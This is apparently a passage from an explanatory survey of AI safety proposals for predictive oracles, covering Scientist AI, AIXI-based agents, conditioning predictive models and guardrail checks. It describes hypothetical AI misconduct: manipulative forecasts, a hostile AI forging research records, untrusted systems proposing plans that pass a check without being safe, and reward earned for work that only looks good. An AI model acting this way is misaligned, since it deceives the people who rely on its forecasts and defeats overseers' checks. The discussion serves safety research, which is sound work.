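*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a predictor deliberately built without goals. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another answers questions by weighing those theories. People could use it to do research or to check the actions that other AI systems propose.

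*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the safety argument, in which training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. The training data also separate claims from facts. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's statement that its product is safe counts as evidence that the company made the statement, and the predictor has to judge separately whether the product is safe.

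The 2026 paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such coordinated errors are rare among the predictors that training starts from, and nothing in training rewards them. This argument doesn't carry over directly to ξ_U, where one short program with manipulative inhabitants could coordinate all the errors. Even for Scientist AI, the result doesn't cover deliberate misuse, and Bengio and colleagues state that it doesn't prevent anyone from using the predictor inside an agent.

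### How little it takes to make an agent

Building an agent with the oracle takes only a short program that repeatedly queries it for forecasts and carries out the action with the highest expected utility. Wyeth thinks this AIXI approximation would probably kill its users. Someone who didn't want to write the program could try asking the oracle for an agent's code.

Users might also build an agent unintentionally. Armstrong's essay *Tools want to become agents* considers a planning system that must find the best way to reach a goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the system itself, which may be more capable than anything else the owner has, so the best plan may be to let the system act. A user who searches for the highest-scoring plan could find one like this, even though ξ_U has no preference for such plans.

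Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Karnofsky's proposal and argues that it would not last, because agents have two advantages over tools, one of which is speed. If human approval takes half the time of each decision in a trading system, removing the human doubles its speed, and a firm that keeps the human loses to one that doesn't. People may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, and the humans still helped a great deal by choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games.

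The pressure to remove people from decisions depends on how much of the total time they take up. If a vaccine trial lasts 300 days and experts spend three days on the decision, removing them saves about 1% of the time. If a plan has hundreds of steps that each take an hour to carry out and a day to approve, removing the approval makes it 25 times faster. Drexler points out that people can set objectives for AI research and monitor it without approving every step. He does not extend this argument to applications that act directly on the world.

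The second advantage is intelligence, since an agent can choose which calculations to make and which data to collect. For instance, a trial that stops once the evidence is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients of a fixed-size trial. The oracle already calculates its forecasts exactly, so only more informative data would improve them. But people can choose experiments too, and Bengio and colleagues explain how to turn predictions into experimental designs without a reward-seeking agent. With an exact oracle, the case for agents rests mostly on speed and convenience.

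### Ten vaccines, or any plan at all

Suppose a new virus is spreading. A health agency could use the oracle to compare ten vaccine designs from its own scientists, or to search for any plan that would end the pandemic.

The comparison needs few rollouts, and little can go wrong with it. With an error of 0.05 and a 1% chance of failure, Hoeffding's formula gives 1,521 rollouts per design, or 15,210 in all. Even if every forecast were false, the agency could do no worse than pick the worst of its own ten designs. A choice among ten options carries about 3.3 bits of information, whereas a written plan of a few pages can carry thousands. A wider search is also more likely to include a plan that makes the agency's measurements misleading. If one plan in 1,000 does so, a list of ten has only about a 1% chance of including one.

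But the list may not contain a design that works. If each design has an independent 10% chance of working, a random choice succeeds 10% of the time and a perfect choice 65%, so the oracle could make a large difference. In the other 35% of cases no design works, and with people dying, the agency will be tempted to ask for more.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, describe a question between these two. The user gives the model a record of a researcher starting a project, then asks it to predict the record a year later. An accurate prediction has to include what the researcher would have discovered. Hubinger and colleagues consider this the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models, provided the model predicts people and not other AI systems. They therefore limit the method to what a group of highly capable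 people could achieve in, say, five years. That work need only include finding the answer, since real researchers can carry it out.

The user can make the predicted work better by asking for a more impressive record. But an impressive record may be more likely to come from an AI than from people, and a hostile AI could put anything in it. Let p be the prior probability that a hostile AI is writing, and c the probability that people would produce a record this good. If the AI would certainly produce one, the probability that it is the author is

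p / (p + (1 − p)·c)

With p at one in a million, here is how this changes as the request becomes more ambitious:

| Probability that people produce such a record | Probability that a hostile AI wrote it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The figures are made up, but the pattern follows from Bayes' rule, so a more accurate oracle would not remove it. Asking for too little is also risky, because a less careful group may cause a catastrophe in the meantime. Hubinger and colleagues expect that users will have to trade one risk against the other.

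### Who can tell a good plan from a bad one?

The agency's scientists understand the ten designs because they wrote them, and a trial will test the chosen one before most people receive it. But the scientists may not understand every step of a plan that ends the pandemic, and some steps may be impossible to reverse. If the score is the number of reported cases, the search may also return a plan to stop testing, since that may be the easiest way to bring the number to zero.

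Branwen's essay doubts that human checking is enough. A summary may leave out the drawback that people would care about most, and people check less carefully the more they trust the tool. Some answers can be checked without trusting the tool. Anyone can multiply two proposed factors to see whether they give the right number, so it is safe to search for factors as widely as one likes. A vaccine can be only partly checked this way. If 30,000 people receive it and none has a certain side effect, that side effect probably occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 people, but the trial can't rule out effects that appear after it ends.

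The oracle could also help with the checking. Hubinger and colleagues would not trust a forecast that the world will look good after someone deploys a powerful AI, because that AI could make a ruined world look good on camera. They would probably trust a forecast of ruin. Under this approach, the agency would use forecasts only to reject plans. It would reject some good plans if a manipulative hypothesis in ξ_U produced false forecasts of disaster.

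The guardrail in the 2026 Scientist AI paper is a more precise version of this check. It compares the odds of a specified harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it gives none, and withholds the answer if the odds rise by more than a set factor. Suppose the limit is a doubling:

- A plan that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 3% roughly triples the odds, so the system withholds it.
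- A plan that raises the probability from 60% to 70% multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, so the system releases it, although it adds five times as many percentage points of risk.

This rule could let dangerous plans through in a pandemic, when the risk of harm is already high. The agency could also limit the increase in probability itself.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) criticises the use of Scientist AI as a guardrail. Its proofs imply that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. It also argues that if the filter is as capable as the untrusted AI it guards, there is no clear reason to use that AI.

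An untrusted system could propose plans for the oracle to score. There could be a reason to do this, because finding a rare plan can take far more queries than scoring it. But the system could learn what the check measures and propose plans that pass it without being safe. *AI Safety* therefore recommends surrounding a predictor used this way with other controls that are at least partly independent of it.

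### Keeping the oracle in careful hands

One careful team doesn't make the oracle safe if other people can use it. Hubinger and colleagues note that training a powerful predictor takes a lot of resources, but trying a new question on it takes few. A member of the team might ask about their future great-grandchildren, or about stock prices in the year they plan to retire, and get an answer written to manipulate them. If each user has a 1% chance per year of asking something dangerous (a made-up figure), the chance that at least one user does so in a given year is about 10% with ten users and nearly 100% with 1,000.

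Others would do it on purpose. Governments and terrorists might try to extract weapon designs from predicted worlds. Bengio and colleagues warn that some operators may deliberately deploy self-preserving agents for profit, out of malice or because they want AI to replace humanity.

Restricting the questions may be easier than restricting the users. The health agency could offer a service that accepts vaccine designs in a fixed format, scores them by a fixed measure and returns only a ranking, so users couldn't ask it for an agent's code. The agency would still have to check what people submit, because a service that ranks medicines might also rank poisons. An oracle that accepts any string is much harder to police, because the operator has to recognise every dangerous history, including disguised ones.

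On this task, the case for safety holds for the list of ten designs but is much weaker for the open search, where the outcome depends on how well people judge plans they didn't write. The case also assumes that whoever has the oracle will keep to the safer question even when it isn't enough.

### What three safeguards can do

The remaining risks come from the oracle's answer, the user's question, the execution of the plan, and the person who holds the oracle. Three common safeguards are planning only a short way ahead, being pessimistic when the evidence is ambiguous, and comparing only plans that people wrote.

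| Source of risk | Short horizon | Pessimism about ambiguity | Only human-written plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: the forecast is wrong about the world | Errors come to light sooner | Avoids plans whose forecasts depend on the universal machine | Limits the damage to the worst plan on the list |
| Question: the score omits something people want | Removes the payoff from long schemes, but ignores late harm | Gives low scores to futures that people can't judge | Excludes most plans that satisfy only the wording |
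| Execution: someone makes a mistake, or conditions change | The agent can ask again after each step | The agent stops for advice in unfamiliar situations | Staff know the plan and can notice departures from it |
| Holder: the user wants a harmful result | No protection | No protection | No protection |

Each safeguard has a drawback. For example, an agent with a 12-month horizon gives no weight to harm that a vaccine causes after 18 months. The agent can reduce this problem by having people estimate the value of the situation at the end of the horizon, but then it relies on their judgement of what comes later.

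A pessimistic agent may give up a plan with a better average forecast. Suppose oracles for two universal machines give design A success probabilities of 80% and 40%, and design B 60% and 55%. A has the higher average, 60% against 57.5%, but the agent picks B because B's worst forecast is 55% and A's is 40%. The agent needs both oracles to make this comparison.

Restricting the agent to human-written plans protects against the widest range of errors, but it also gives up the most, because the agent can then never use the oracle to find new plans. A malicious holder of the oracle can leave out all three safeguards, so only controlling access to the oracle can protect against malicious use.

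### Wyeth's view in 2026

By 2026 Wyeth thought the picture of an agent built around a predictor had turned out to be fairly accurate. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, he describes pretrained networks, which are trained only to predict data, as close to black-box predictors. Developers can inspect their probabilities but mostly not their inner workings. Developers then turn these networks into agents by training them with rewards. This training produces behaviour without any explicit plan to inspect, whereas someone who attaches a utility function to an oracle can at least see where the goal enters.

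Wyeth hopes that future methods will keep the predictor accessible, and that developers can build in two of the safeguards above. Training only on short-term feedback might make systems short-sighted, and detecting situations unlike the training data might make them cautious. He is sceptical of trying to give an AI human values directly, and has more confidence in a system that does limited damage while it repeatedly asks people to clarify its goals.

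A commenter objects that AIXI theory ignores inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system actually adopt the goal its developers chose. AIXI has whatever goal its designer writes down, but training may produce something else. Wyeth replies with three ways in which a system trained on reward could end up pursuing another goal:

- The rewards stop when the system goes into use, and whatever it learned to pursue no longer makes sense.
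- The system becomes far more intelligent, thinks about itself in a new way and stops caring about reward.
- It always preferred something that merely went along with reward, and one day the two come apart.

After discussions with Cohen, Wyeth takes the second and especially the third less seriously than before. Developers reward these systems on a very wide range of tasks and through many changes of circumstance, so he suspects that a system that generalises well enough to be dangerous would also generalise to seeking reward. He fears that an AIXI approximation would be a competent reward-seeker, so this isn't reassuring in itself. He says he is still confused about the question.

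The commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement who treats reward as communication interprets current practice differently. Developers mostly train a network on human data and then reward it over short episodes, through a channel that is fairly hard to tamper with. Short episodes are easy to judge, and the pretraining makes it easier to predict how the system will interpret a reward. On this view, developers will move to longer tasks only if rewards still convey what they want. Wyeth expects systems that work on a task for weeks and keep learning from rewards as they work. The two views therefore differ mainly on whether people can still judge the work as tasks get longer. If they can't, a system could earn reward for work that only looks good, as plan B earned a high score for a picture of a healthy patient.

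Wyeth also now thinks that superintelligent AI may arrive quite soon, partly because his earlier ideas about the limits of language models led to poor predictions. He is moving from curiosity-driven theory to direct safety work. AIXI Labs plans to develop cautious variants of AIXI based on Cohen's research and adapt them to agents built from language models. One of its members now considers coordination between people even more important than the technical problem, because without it even the technology for controlling AI could become a weapon.
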